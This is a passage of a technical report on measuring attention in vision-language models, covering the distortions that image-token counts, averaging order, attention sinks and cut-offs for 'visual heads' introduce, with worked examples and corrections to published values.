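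Qwen2.5-VL gives the image almost twice as much total attention as LLaVA-1.5 does, but less than a third as much per image token. The two versions of the AEI give conflicting results from the same data. The maximum possible AEI for text is about 31 in Qwen2.5-VL and 5.9 in LLaVA-1.5. Qwen2.5-VL reaches 46% of its maximum and LLaVA-1.5 reaches 72%. These percentages equal the text's summed attention in each model, so dividing the AEI by its maximum restores the ranking by summed attention.

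The ranking flips because Qwen2.5-VL has 6.2 times as many image tokens as LLaVA-1.5, but its odds of image against text are only 3.0 times as high (1.19 against 0.40). If the two models scored tokens alike, the odds would also differ by a factor of 6.2. If both gave the image the same total, the factor would be 1. Qwen2.5-VL therefore looks more visual when compared against equal totals and less visual when compared against equal scores per token. With equal text lengths, summed attention and an MDI computed from the same averages will rank the two models differently whenever the ratio of the odds lies between 1 and the ratio of the image token counts.

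In an earlier version of their paper, Wu and colleagues attributed Qwen2.5-VL's higher MDI partly to its architecture, which they describe as more deeply integrated than LLaVA-1.5's. The comparison can't establish this, because the models also differ in token count, training data and language model. The current version treats comparisons between models as observational and the indices as diagnostic rather than causal.

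A model can also have a high MDI while still giving much of its attention to the visual input. VideoLLaMA3-7B, a video model, had an MDI of 157.53 in its last two layers. Its AEI for text was 76.26. Together, these figures imply that text made up about 0.7% of the input tokens and received about half of the attention, with the other half going to the video frames. This estimate is rough because the two indices may average over questions differently. Wu and colleagues concluded that the frames were effectively marginalised, which is hard to reconcile with a share of attention anywhere near half.

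### Why the order of averaging matters

Within a single head, the MDI does not depend on the number of image tokens, but published values are averages over many heads. Wu and colleagues average the attention weights over heads, then over generated tokens, then over questions. Because they average the weights before taking their ratio, the resulting MDI does depend on the number of image tokens.

An example constructed for this report shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model has two heads and the input has 100 text tokens. One head attends only to text. In the other, each image token adds 0.01 to the ratio of image attention to text attention, so its MDI is exactly 1 for any number of image tokens. Neither head's scores change as the number of image tokens rises.

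| | 576 image tokens | 2,880 image tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Summed image attention, text-only head | 0 | 0 |
| Summed image attention, other head | 0.852 | 0.966 |
| Average of the two heads | 0.426 | 0.483 |
| MDI from the average | 7.8 | 30.8 |

The MDI quadruples even though neither head changes. The head that attends to the image already gives it 85% of its attention, so its sum can rise only slightly, and the text-only head adds nothing at any token count. Average image attention therefore barely rises, while the number of tokens it is divided by rises fivefold. At Qwen2.5-VL's 3,584 tokens, the MDI in this example would be 37.8, or 4.9 times its value at 576. The measured MDI of Qwen2.5-VL is only 2.1 times that of LLaVA-1.5. Averaging over heads could therefore produce a gap that large alone, although the example does not show that it did.

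Computing a ratio for each head before averaging avoids the problem. The MDI is unsuitable for this because it is infinite for a text-only head. Its inverse, the weight of an average image token relative to an average text token, is 0 for the text-only head and 1 for the other, so the mean is 0.5 at both token counts. A few strongly visual heads can dominate such a mean, so it would be better to show the whole distribution, or at least the median.

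The MDI also depends on how it is averaged over questions. Dividing the average attention sums by the average token counts gives an MDI of about 25 for Qwen2.5-VL and 12 for LLaVA-1.5, not 33.1 and 15.6. The higher values probably come from computing attention per token for each question and then averaging, which gives short questions more influence. Suppose text gets 0.456 of the attention in each of two questions, one with 60 text tokens and the other with 176, for an average of 118. Attention per text token is 0.0076 in the short question and 0.0026 in the long one, for a mean of 0.0051, whereas dividing 0.456 by the average length gives 0.0039. With Qwen2.5-VL's image figures, 0.0051 gives an MDI of 34 and 0.0039 gives about 25.

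The choice of layers matters even when the token count is the same. Wu and colleagues also tested larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL, which cut images into tokens in the same way as the 7-billion-parameter model. In the last two layers, the MDI fell with size, from 33.10 at 7 billion parameters to 26.03 at 32 billion and 24.46 at 72 billion. In the middle two layers it rose, from 21.12 to 54.96 and 92.21. By this measure, the largest model's attention is the least weighted towards text of the three in the last two layers, but the most in the middle two.

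### Checking the published values

Some of the values that Wu and colleagues print do not follow from the sums and token counts in their appendix. For the last two layers of Kimi-VL, they print an MDI of 28.39, but the appendix figures give about 2.8. The decimal point was probably misplaced. The text AEI in the same row, 2.59, also fits the smaller value. With an MDI of 2.8, it implies that text made up about 5% of the input, which is plausible for a model that uses many image tokens, whereas an MDI of 28.39 would require 36%.

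The correction moves Kimi-VL from second to last among the image models in how strongly they favour text in the late layers. Its uncorrected MDI of 28.39 is lower only than Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, while its corrected value of 2.8 is far lower than all the others.

For LLaVA-1.5, the current version of the paper reports an AEI for text of 3.36, but the appendix implies about 4.2. The earlier version reported 4.23, which agrees with the appendix, and an MDI of 17.37.

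The earlier version has a different problem with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its AEI for text falls from 14.24 in the first two layers to 1.42 in the last two, while its MDI rises from 2.26 to 33.10. An AEI of 14.24 is impossible with an MDI of 2.26, because the AEI for text never exceeds the MDI when text has the advantage. In the appendix figures, the AEI of the last two layers is about 14, so the two AEI entries may have been swapped. If so, Wu and colleagues had no basis for concluding from the apparent fall that complex architectures use attention less efficiently.

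This suggests that anyone reusing published values of the indices should recompute them, which is possible only if the paper reports summed attention and both token counts. It does not undermine the definitions of the indices.

### Regions, area and a common grid

Some studies measure which part of the image gets the attention, rather than how much the whole image gets. They need a different normalisation because a large object covers more tokens than a small one.

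In their study of objects in unusual surroundings, Merlo and colleagues divided the attention on the target object by the attention on the rest of the picture. If a model cuts the picture into five times as many tokens and scores them in the same way, both amounts grow by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. The ratio also doesn't depend on the length of the text, but it doesn't measure how attention is split between image and text.

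The ratio depends on the object's size. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the picture produces a ratio of 0.07 for an object that covers a sixteenth of the picture and 0.33 for one that covers a quarter. On photographs without added noise, the average ratio was about 0.19, which the same head would produce for an object that covers 16% of the picture. Without knowing the object's area, a reader can't tell whether 0.19 means the object received more attention than an even spread would give it.

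Merlo and colleagues found lower ratios when they repeated the analysis on VISIONS, a separate set of indoor photographs, and they suggest that relative object size may be one reason. Dividing the ratio by the object's area relative to the rest of the picture would have tested this. Object size is less likely to affect their main comparisons, because they replaced the original object with others in roughly the same region of the same photograph.

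Area is also the natural unit for comparing models that divide images into tokens differently. A researcher can lay the same grid over the image for every model, say 16 by 16 cells, and spread each token's weight evenly over the area it covers. The attention on each cell is then comparable across models. In the earlier example of refinement, the weight per token fell by more than three quarters, but the weight on the object's area rose only slightly.

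That small rise remains on a common grid because the cells still add up to the summed image attention. Dividing each cell by that sum removes the rise and leaves a map of where attention goes within the image. A common grid can therefore make the location of attention comparable across models, but not the amount.

Some models' image tokens do not map onto a grid without further decisions. LLaVA-NeXT covers every part of the picture twice, once in a tile and once in the overview, and its row-end tokens cover no area. BLIP-2's tokens have no position on the grid. Even when tokens do map onto a grid, each one also reflects the surroundings of its patch.

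Within one model, a simpler correction is to compare each image token's weight with the mean over that image's tokens. Wang and Li count a token as evidence for an answer if its weight is more than 1.5 times this mean. Under a fixed cut-off of 0.1%, if a head attended equally to all tokens, every image token would qualify in an image of 576 tokens and none would in an image of 2,880.

### Counting only the overview

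Another way to keep the number of tokens constant is to count only some of them. LLaVA-OneVision, like LLaVA-NeXT, uses an overview and a varying number of tiles. Merlo and colleagues counted only the overview tokens in their attention analysis. They also set the attention on the first token in the sequence to zero and rescaled the rest, a common treatment for attention sinks.

The overview always has the same grid, which makes it easy to find the tokens that cover an object. But the tiles still compete for weight in the softmax even when they are left out of the count. Suppose a head attends equally to every token and the input has 70 text tokens. If an overview of 576 tokens is the only image input, it gets 89.2% of the attention. Adding four tiles cuts the overview's share to 19.5% but raises the whole image's share to 97.6%. A study that reported the overview's share as attention to the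 image would therefore find a steep fall, even though attention to the image rose.

The ratio that Merlo and colleagues use is less vulnerable, since the tiles may take weight from the object and its surroundings in equal measure. But if a head attended to the tiles for the object's fine detail and to the overview for the general scene, the ratio would understate attention to the object. Including the tile tokens and mapping them onto the same picture would show whether this happens.

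### Adding up scores before the softmax

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Look on Demand*, tried to rule out dilution by comparing the scores from which the softmax computes the weights. They examined attention from the first token of the answer as Qwen3-VL-8B answered 232 science questions with pictures. The average score of a text token was about 2.5 times that of an image token. To check that the large number of image tokens did not explain this difference, they also summed the scores for text and for image tokens, and the text total was still higher.

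These sums have no clear meaning because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. Adding the same constant to every score leaves all the weights unchanged but changes the sums, and it changes the larger group's sum more. Suppose 100 text tokens have a score of 2 and 500 image tokens have a score of 1. The totals are 200 for text and 500 for the image. Subtracting 1.5 from every score changes them to 50 and −250, but the image still gets 65% of the attention. The ratio of average scores also changes, from 2 to −1. Only the difference between the averages stays the same, at 1.

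The appendix of *Look on Demand* notes that scores for LLaVA-1.6-7B can be negative, so their sum has no clear probabilistic interpretation, and it reports attention per token and total attention instead. The same objection applies to Qwen3-VL-8B, and would apply even if all its scores were positive.

It isn't entirely clear which quantity the Qwen3-VL-8B figures show, because the method description refers to extracting attention weights, which exist only after the softmax. If the totals are sums of those weights, they are ordinary summed attention and the finding holds.

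The LLaVA-1.6 results are easier to interpret. Text tokens had the higher average weight. The image had the higher total weight in the early layers, but text had the higher total in deeper ones. Because the image has far more tokens, the deeper layers must have scored text tokens well above image tokens, as with the models in *LLaVA-Mini*.

To aggregate scores correctly, one has to exponentiate them before adding them up. The logarithm of the image's sum minus the logarithm of the text's sum is the log-odds of image against text:

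$$\ln\frac{A}{1-A} = \ln\frac{M}{T} + \ln\frac{v}{t}$$

A constant added to every score cancels out, and the token counts appear in a separate term. If a study reports both terms for each head, readers can apply their own assumption about extra tokens. For the Qwen2.5-VL average, the left-hand side is 0.18 and the count term is 3.41, which leaves −3.24 for the difference in scores. For the LLaVA-1.5 average, the left-hand side is −0.92 and the count term is 1.59, which leaves −2.51.

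## How do attention sinks distort the comparison?

The log-odds separate the effect of token counts from that of scores, but computing them still requires classifying every token as image or text. Much of the attention weight in a trained model goes to attention sinks. The strongest sink is usually near the start of the text, and others form inside the image. How a researcher counts these sinks can make the measured gap between two models several times larger or smaller.

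### Why heads use a sink

Softmax weights sum to 1, so an attention head must assign its full weight at every position, even though some heads have something to retrieve at only a few. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) gives the example of a head in the language model Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. At other positions, spreading the weight over ordinary tokens would add a mix of their contents to the output. The head instead puts nearly all the weight on one token whose value vector is close to zero.

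Ran-Milo proves that softmax attention needs a sink to solve a simplified task, in which the model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger and zero everywhere else. Any one-layer softmax model that does this almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention on the start token at every position except the trigger. Attention to ordinary tokens would keep the output near zero only if their value vectors were close to zero, but then the head could not output their average at the trigger. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees a sink only at some position in some layer. If the weights don't have to sum to 1, as in ReLU attention, a model can solve the task exactly with no weight on the start token.

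*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives a related explanation, that sinks keep the tokens' representations from blending too much as they pass through the layers.

The start token makes a good sink because every later token can attend to it. It can attend only to itself, so its vectors stay the same whatever text follows. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, examined these vectors in LLaMA3-8B. The start token's key is short but lies at a small angle to the other tokens' queries, which gives it a high attention score for almost any query. Its value vector is much shorter than those of other tokens. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average. On texts of 64 tokens, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B had a sink, as did 92% in LLaMA2-7B, from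 which the language model in LLaVA-1.5-7B descends. The percentage fell as texts grew longer, so this measure of sinks itself depends on the token count.

### Sinks inside the image

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, noticed that LLaVA-1.5-7B gives high attention to certain image tokens whatever the question is about. The same spots on the picture light up for "knife" and for "cup". In the model's hidden states (the vectors that pass from layer to layer), these tokens have extreme values in two fixed dimensions, numbers 1415 and 2533. The start token has extreme values in the same two dimensions. For a hidden state $x$ with $D$ dimensions, they therefore compute

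$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \{1415,\,2533\}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} x_i^2}}$$

and call an image token a sink if $\phi$ is at least 20. In the published example, Kang and colleagues give a value of 5.8 for an image token that is relevant to the question, while an irrelevant image token and the start token both score above 50. The dimensions depend on the language model. In LLaVA-1.5-13B they are numbers 2100 and 4743, and InternVL2-8B has only one, number 3584.

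Sinks tend to lie in the background, but only slightly more often than image tokens overall. In one set of photographs, 90.5% of sinks were in the background, compared with 82.9% of all image tokens.

Performance barely changed when Kang and colleagues blocked attention from the text to the image sinks, but it dropped markedly when they blocked the same number of random image tokens. They concluded that the attention on sinks was spare and could be used elsewhere. In heads that gave the image at least 20% of their attention, and most of that to ordinary image tokens, they took 60% of the weight from all sinks, including the start token, and shared it among the ordinary image tokens in proportion to their existing weights.

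Redistributing attention in selected heads raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 50.0 to 53.7 on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, and from 3.3 to 9.3 on MMVP, a test of visual details. The score rose less on GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, from 62.0 to 63.5. Qwen2-VL-7B gained 2.3 points on VizWiz, 3.5 on MMVP and 0.2 on GQA. The choice of heads mattered, because when attention was redistributed in every head, LLaVA-1.5-7B stopped producing usable answers and scored zero on all three benchmarks tested.

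A later test casts doubt on the idea that image sinks waste attention the model needs. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) moved attention from the image sinks alone to the rest of the image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, attention on the object in question rose by a factor of up to 2.6, but accuracy stayed flat. The model also kept working when they did this in all heads. The collapse in LLaVA-1.5-7B therefore probably came from taking weight off the start token, which idle heads need. Kang and colleagues' gains may also have come more from moving the start token's weight than from moving the image sinks'.

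### Language-model sinks and encoder outliers

In CLIP, the image encoder in LLaVA-1.5, a few output vectors are far longer than the rest. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, found that the language model gives little attention to these vectors and that its own sinks are a different set of image tokens. Those sinks align with the start token after the second layer's feed-forward network, the part of a layer that processes each position separately.

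Removing either the language-model sinks or the encoder's long vectors from LLaVA-1.5-7B's input barely changed its average score, which was 52.7 with all tokens, 52.7 without the sinks and 52.8 without the long vectors. When the language-model sinks were removed, the attention they had received moved to sinks in the system prompt.

Researchers disagree about whether the encoder's long vectors carry useful information. Fan and colleagues averaged each image's long vectors and found a similarity above 0.99 between different images. This suggests the vectors hold almost nothing specific to an image, but averaging can hide differences between individual tokens. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) takes the opposite view and trains a separate connector so that the language model can make better use of these vectors. The pruning result doesn't settle the matter, because a model that was never trained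 to use these tokens may do just as well without them even if they carry useful information.

The language model's own sinks are the main concern when comparing attention. Zhang and colleagues measured them in ten models, counting an image token as a sink if it lay outside the relevant object and received at least 100 times the average attention per image token. Sinks received 2% of the attention within the image in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B, which use the same image encoder but different language models. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they received 66%.

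The overall size of the hidden state, a measure similar to Kang and colleagues' test, identified the sinks in models built on Qwen3 and Mistral but not in Gemma 4. In all families, the sinks' keys pointed in the same direction as the key of the main text sink. When Zhang and colleagues gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, those tokens received more than 90% of the attention within the image.

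They also removed the image sinks by editing their keys. In the four models with clear image sinks and no sliding window (a limit on how far back a position can attend), the text sink's share of attention rose by 10 to 21 percentage points, attention on the object stayed the same, and accuracy changed by at most three points. They describe the image sinks' attention as borrowed from the text sink. Much of this would follow from the softmax formula, because lowering one token's score multiplies all the other weights by the same factor, so the token that already has the most weight gains the most. The small change in accuracy is better evidence that the image sinks' attention did not reflect use of the image.

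### Two opposite errors

Return to the indifferent head, which scores every ordinary token equally, and add a start token worth 1,000 ordinary tokens in the softmax denominator. With 70 text tokens and 576 image tokens, the image gets

$$\frac{576}{576 + 70 + 1000} = 35\%$$

With 2,880 image tokens, the image gets 73% of the attention. Leaving out the start token and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 changes the figures to 89% and 98%.

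Counting the start token as text inflates text dominance. At 576 image tokens, this count gives text 65% of the attention, and 61 of those 65 percentage points go to the start token, which carries almost no information. The head gives each ordinary word and each image token the same attention, so the MDI is 1 without the start token, but including it raises the MDI to about 15.

Image sinks cause the opposite error. Suppose four of the image tokens are sinks that each receive as much attention as 250 ordinary tokens. With 576 image tokens, the image's share of attention rises from 35% to 60%, although the head retrieves no more information from the image.

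| Treatment of sinks | 576 image tokens | 2,880 image tokens | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token counted as text, no image sinks | 35% | 73% | 38 |
| Start token counted as text, four image sinks counted as image | 60% | 78% | 19 |
| All sinks left out | 89% | 98% | 8 |

The head treats ordinary tokens the same way throughout, yet the gap in image share between the two token counts ranges from 8 to 38 points. The ranking can also change. If the start token in the model with 2,880 image tokens were worth 10,000 ordinary tokens instead of 1,000, that model's image share would be 22%, below the 35% of the model with 576 image tokens.

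Real models differ this much in the strength of their text sinks. In Zhang and colleagues' measurements, the main text sink received 74% of the question's attention in Qwen3-VL-8B and 49% in Pixtral-12B. In Gemma-4-12B it received only 10%, even in the layers that can attend to it. Where the text sink receives 74% in Qwen3-VL-8B, the image tokens together can receive at most 26%, however the model uses the picture.

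### Does the number of image sinks grow with the token count?

In the example with image sinks, the gap depends on whether a model with more image tokens also has more sinks. With four sinks at 2,880 tokens, the image gets 78% of the attention. If each of the five blocks of 576 tokens had its own four sinks, there would be 20 in total and the image would get 88%.

Zhang and colleagues measured three sets of photographs that produced different token counts. All the figures below except the text sink's share come from the layer where each model's image sinks are strongest.

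| Model | Image tokens | Sinks per image | Sinks' share of attention within the image | Text sink's share of all attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | about 3,300 | 3.9 | 66% | 74% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12,194 | 6.1 | 69% | 72% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | about 3,300 | 4.9 | 73% | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 12,194 | 7.6 | 76% | 67% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1,987 | 1.8 | 28% | 65% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 2,555 | 2.5 | 41% | 64% |

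In the Qwen3-VL models, images with 12,194 tokens had about 1.6 times as many sinks as images with 3,300, although they had 3.7 times as many tokens. The cut-off may explain part of the increase in sinks. A hundred times the equal share is 3% of the attention within the image at 3,300 tokens but 0.8% at 12,194, so weaker tokens qualify in the larger images. The sinks' combined share hardly changed. The figures imply that the strongest sink held about 38% at both token counts in Qwen3-VL-8B, and about 32% at the lower count and 28% at the higher in Qwen3-VL-4B.

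In InternVL3.5-8B, which cuts images into tiles, the number of sinks rose slightly faster than the number of tokens. This would fit the idea that each tile adds its own sinks, but the evidence is only two averages from different photographs. A proper test would encode the same photographs with different numbers of tiles and define a sink by a fixed share of attention or by the direction of its key vector.

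The last column gives some evidence on whether "same scores" or "same total" is the better assumption. If a single head gave the text sink 74% of its attention and the image the remaining 26%, multiplying the image tokens by 3.7 with unchanged scores would cut the text sink's share to about 44%. In Qwen3-VL-8B it fell only to 72%, which is much closer to what a fixed total would give. This is not conclusive, because the photographs differ and the figure averages over heads. In heads that give the text sink nearly all or nearly none of their attention, its share would barely change under either assumption.

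Zhang and colleagues ran Gemma 4 on the same pictures at two token budgets. Most of the model's layers have a sliding attention window. At the full budget of 1,120 tokens, the image fills so much of this window that the question can't attend to the text before the image. Cutting the budget to 280 tokens brought that text into the window. In the sliding-window layers of Gemma-4-12B, the image's share of attention fell from 60% to 14%, while the share going to the earlier text rose from zero to 49%. If the attention scores had stayed the same, the reduction in image tokens alone would have lowered the image's share to about 27%. The rest of the drop plausibly comes from this added text, although the coarser picture may also have contributed.

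Gemma 4's image sinks also differ in having value vectors of ordinary size, and they supply most of the attention output in the layers where they are strongest. Removing them from Gemma-4-12B changed its output far more than removing image sinks did in the other model families. It would therefore be a mistake to treat every heavily attended image token as an empty sink.

### Models that don't need a start-token sink

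Some models give idle heads another way to do nothing. One is a learned sink term. Like the added constant mentioned earlier, it enlarges the softmax denominator, but the model learns its size, $e^b$:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s_i}}$$

Gu and colleagues tested a version in which the model learns an extra key with a value vector of zero, so the size of the term varies with the query. In a small language model, the share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 18% to zero, and 73% of heads had a sink on the extra key instead. The model predicted text as well as before.

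If $e^b$ has the weight of 1,000 ordinary tokens, the indifferent head gives 35% of its attention to the 576 image tokens and 4% to the 70 text tokens, and the other 61% goes to no token. In a model with an equally strong start token, the image's share is the same, but text has 65% and the MDI is 15 instead of 1. Two models could therefore handle the image identically and still differ by a factor of 15 on a standard index of text dominance.

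Gated attention leaves the denominator alone. The head computes its weighted average as usual and then multiplies it by a gate $g$, which the model computes for each position:

$$o = g \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes gating as a way for heads to suppress their output directly, and Ran-Milo notes that sinks don't appear in gated models. An idle head can close its gate, and its attention weights can then fall on any tokens. If it scored all tokens equally, it would put 89% of its attention on the image while outputting almost nothing. Without a sink, the softmax denominator lacks the large start-token term, so raw image attention looks higher than in an ordinary softmax model. Multiplying the weights by the gate before averaging over heads corrects for closed gates.

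Other designs don't require attention weights to sum to a fixed total. Gu and colleagues trained models of about a billion parameters in which a sigmoid function sets each weight separately, without normalising. Only 2% of heads had a sink, compared with 45% under softmax, and the models predicted text almost as well. In such a model, extra image tokens take no weight away from the text, and the summed image attention can exceed 1, so it can't be meaningfully compared with a softmax share.

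### What the remedies leave unequal

The most common remedy is to drop the sinks and rescale the remaining weights, as Merlo and colleagues did with the first token. This removes the text dominance that the sinks create, but not the effect of the number of image tokens.

Always dropping the first token can also miss the sink. In InternVL3-8B, the main text sink is a newline in the system prompt, and in Gemma 4 it is a marker that opens a turn in the conversation. Dropping image tokens because they receive a lot of attention is riskier. In the two InternVL models where Zhang and colleagues found only faint image sinks, about 85% of the tokens above their cut-off lay on the object in question, so a filter based on attention alone would remove the evidence that the model had found the object. Filtering by key direction avoids most of these problems, but it requires access to the keys as well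 as the attention weights.

Rescaling each head separately also gives idle heads the same weight as active ones. Suppose one head puts 99% of its attention on the start token, 0.9% on the image and 0.1% on other text, while a second puts 10% on the start token, 30% on the image and 60% on other text. After removing the start token and rescaling, the image's share is 90% in the idle head and 33% in the active one, for an average of 62%. Averaging the two heads before rescaling gives 34%. Averaging first is better for summarizing the whole model because idle heads then have little effect on the result.

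Another remedy weights attention by the size of the value vectors. Kang and colleagues transform each token's value vector with the head's output matrix, multiply it by the attention weight, and take the length of the result, $\lVert \alpha_j v_j W_O \rVert$. By this measure, image sinks contribute much less than other image tokens. Zhang and colleagues found the same in Qwen3-VL-8B, where the sinks received 70% of the attention within the image but their combined contribution was 11% as long as the head's full output.

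The start token can still contribute a lot despite its short value vector, because its attention weight is so large. In the same model, its contribution was 66% as long as the full output. If the start token in the worked example has a value vector a tenth as long as the others, it counts for 100 ordinary tokens instead of 1,000. The image's share is then 77% at 576 tokens and 94% at 2,880, a gap of 17 points.

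Value weighting also makes the measure depend on the number of tokens in a new way. Summing the lengths of the weighted value vectors ignores the fact that vectors pointing in different directions partly cancel. If a model cuts a region into finer tokens with more varied value vectors, this sum can grow even when their combined contribution stays the same. It is better to add the image's weighted vectors first and then take the length of the total. Dividing that length by the length of the head's full output adjusts for differences in vector scale between models and layers. The result can exceed 1 when other contributions cancel the image's, so it is not strictly a share.

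Reporting the sinks separately loses the least information. A study can give four figures, for attention on text sinks, image sinks, other text tokens and other image tokens, plus a fifth for a learned sink term if the model has one. Readers can then apply whichever treatment they prefer. The share on sinks still depends on the number of image tokens. In the example, the start token has 61% of the attention at 576 image tokens and 25% at 2,880, though the head is equally idle in both cases. The share also varies by layer. *SAGE* (2026) reports that attention maps in early and late layers look nearly the same for every prompt, while those in middle layers respond to the question. In the Qwen3-based models that Zhang and colleagues tested, image sinks appear near half depth, last until the second-to-last layer and almost disappear in the final one. An average over the last two layers would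 therefore mix a layer full of sinks with one almost free of them.

For a single head, the ratio of ordinary image attention to ordinary text attention avoids most of these difficulties. A start token or a learned sink term adds to the denominator of both, so it cancels. In the worked example, the ratio is 576/70, or 8.2, whether the sink has no weight or as much as 10,000 ordinary tokens. With 2,880 image tokens the ratio rises to 41, entirely because there are more image tokens.

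## Can counts of visual heads be compared?

Many studies count a model's visual heads, which are attention heads classed as specialised for images because they pass a cut-off on some score. The studies report either the number of visual heads or their percentage of all heads in the model. The number of image tokens can change the scores, and even a gradual change in scores can change how many heads pass the cut-off.

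### What makes a head "visual"?

The simplest rule is a cut-off on summed image attention. *Counting Circuits* (2026), a study of how a model counts objects, first used an importance score, with a cut-off of 0.05, to find heads whose removal matters. Of 784 heads, 43 (5.5%) passed. A head also had to give more than 40% of its attention to image tokens.

In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) use summed attention only as a first filter in their search for localisation heads, whose attention outlines the object that a phrase describes. They sort each model's heads by summed image attention and put the cut-off where the curve bends most sharply, which is 0.24 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. From the heads above it, they keep the ten with the lowest spatial entropy for each picture. To compute this entropy, they mark the image tokens with above-average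 attention, group neighbouring marked tokens into clusters, and take the entropy of the cluster sizes, which is zero if there is only one cluster. The localisation heads are those that are most often among the ten across 1,000 pictures. Three of them were enough to find the right object in 86.5% of cases on part of RefCOCO, a set of photographs with phrases that each describe one object.

Other methods score heads by their attention to the relevant part of the image. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) sums attention from the model's output tokens to the image tokens inside the correct box, and calls the 20 highest-scoring heads visual retrieval heads. *Mechanistic Insights into Functional Sparsity in Multimodal LLMs via CoRe Heads* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) computes a similar sum from the question tokens, and contrasts its CoRe heads with "vision heads",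 which are ranked by attention to the whole image. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) applies the same idea to long documents that mix text and pictures. Evidence may cover hundreds of tokens in a picture but only ten in a sentence, so a sum over tokens can favour heads that retrieve from pictures.

In *SparseMM*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead count each head's hits while the model reads out the text in a picture. A head scores a hit if the token it attends to most lies on the word being read. Each hit counts as 1/n, where n is the number of image tokens that cover the word. They report that fewer than 5% of heads are visual.

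Entropy measures don't require marked image regions. *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) looks for heads that give the image a lot of attention and concentrate it on a few image tokens. Bi and colleagues multiply the amount of attention by its concentration to get a single score.

These scores respond differently to a fivefold refinement with unchanged attention scores.

| Score for a head | Effect of five times as many image tokens |
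|---|---|
| Summed image attention | rises |
| Attention per image token | falls |
| Summed attention on the right region | rises |
| Number of hits on the right region | stays the same |
| Hits divided by the region's token count | falls to a fifth |
| Entropy within the image | rises by ln 5 |
| Spatial entropy of clusters | stays the same |

### Why a fixed cut-off fails

Suppose a head counts as visual if its summed image attention is at least $c$. In terms of the token counts $M$ and $T$ and the mean exponentiated scores $v$ and $t$, the head qualifies if

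$$\ln\frac{v}{t} \ge \ln\frac{c}{1-c} - \ln\frac{M}{T}$$

Using five times as many image tokens lowers the right-hand side by ln 5, or about 1.6. With a cut-off of 24% and 70 text tokens, a head counts as visual at 576 image tokens if the average text token gets no more than 26 times the weight of the average image token. At 2,880 image tokens, the limit rises to 130 times. Every head that put between 6% and 24% of its attention on the image at 576 tokens now passes the cut-off with no change in its scores. With a cut-off of 40%, the same happens to heads between 12% and 40%.

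The effect on the count depends on how many heads fall just below the cut-off. There may be many, since Kang and colleagues found low summed image attention in most heads. Suppose that at 576 image tokens, the log-odds of image against text attention in a model's 1,024 heads follow a normal distribution with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so the median head gives 4.7% of its attention to the image. About 112 heads then pass a cut-off of 0.24, compared with about 447 in a model with 2,880 image tokens. A researcher would report about four times as many visual heads in the model with more tokens, although the heads in both models match images and text in the same way.

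Cut-offs on a region's total attention have the same weakness. Park and colleagues report that fewer than 15% of heads score above 0.001 and that between 0% and 4% score above 0.005, depending on the model. These cut-offs differ by a factor of five, and if a head gives the image little attention overall, five times as many image tokens raise its score almost fivefold. We therefore can't conclude from the range of 0% to 4% that some models concentrate visual retrieval in fewer heads than others. A fixed cut-off on attention per token has the opposite bias, because heads fall below it as the number of image tokens rises.

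Some cut-offs are relative to the model's own attention values. *Visual Attention Drifts, but Anchors Hold* (2026) sets the cut-off in each layer at one standard deviation above the layer's mean image attention. Multiplying the image attention of every head in a layer by the same factor doesn't change which heads pass. Dividing by the number of image tokens thus has no effect on the count, but neither does a real doubling of image attention in every head. If the distribution is bell-shaped, about 16% of heads pass, or five in a layer of 32, however much image attention the layer has overall.

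Kang and colleagues tried several cut-offs and found the same localisation heads each time. This supports their choice of heads but gives little information about how many heads score above the cut-off, a count their method never uses.

### Why a top-k list can't show a difference in number

A top-k list avoids the cut-off by fixing the count in advance. Park and colleagues took 20 visual retrieval heads from every model, so the share they report, about 1.7% to 2.6% of all heads, varies only with the total number of heads. Qwen3-VL-8B has 1,152 heads, which gives 1.7%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 784, which gives 2.6%. Localisation heads are similarly constrained, because ten are selected per picture and the selection frequencies therefore add up to ten in every model.

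The same k can also be a very different share of a model's heads. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) ranked the heads of PaliGemma-3B by their average attention per image token and removed the top ones. PaliGemma's language model has only 18 layers of 8 heads, so the largest set scored, 20 heads, is 14% of the total. An AI judge rated 83% of image captions as correct with all heads and 66% without those 20. On questions about the image, the figure was 68% with all heads, 72% without the top five or ten, and 68% without the top 20. The test used only 100 to 200 samples, so a four-point change means little, but the ranking clearly did not find heads that the model needed for those questions.

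Percentages of visual heads are comparable across models only if researchers count heads the same way. In LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, each group of four query heads shares keys and values, so the model has 1,024 query heads but 256 key-value heads. Qwen2-VL-7B has 784 query heads and 112 key-value heads. If 5% of the query heads in each model are visual and no two of them share keys, they use 20% of the key-value heads in the first model and 35% in the second. Published totals can also be wrong. Bi and colleagues list their Phi-3 and Llama-3 models with 24 layers, but the released language models have 32, so a percentage based on the published figure would be a third too high.

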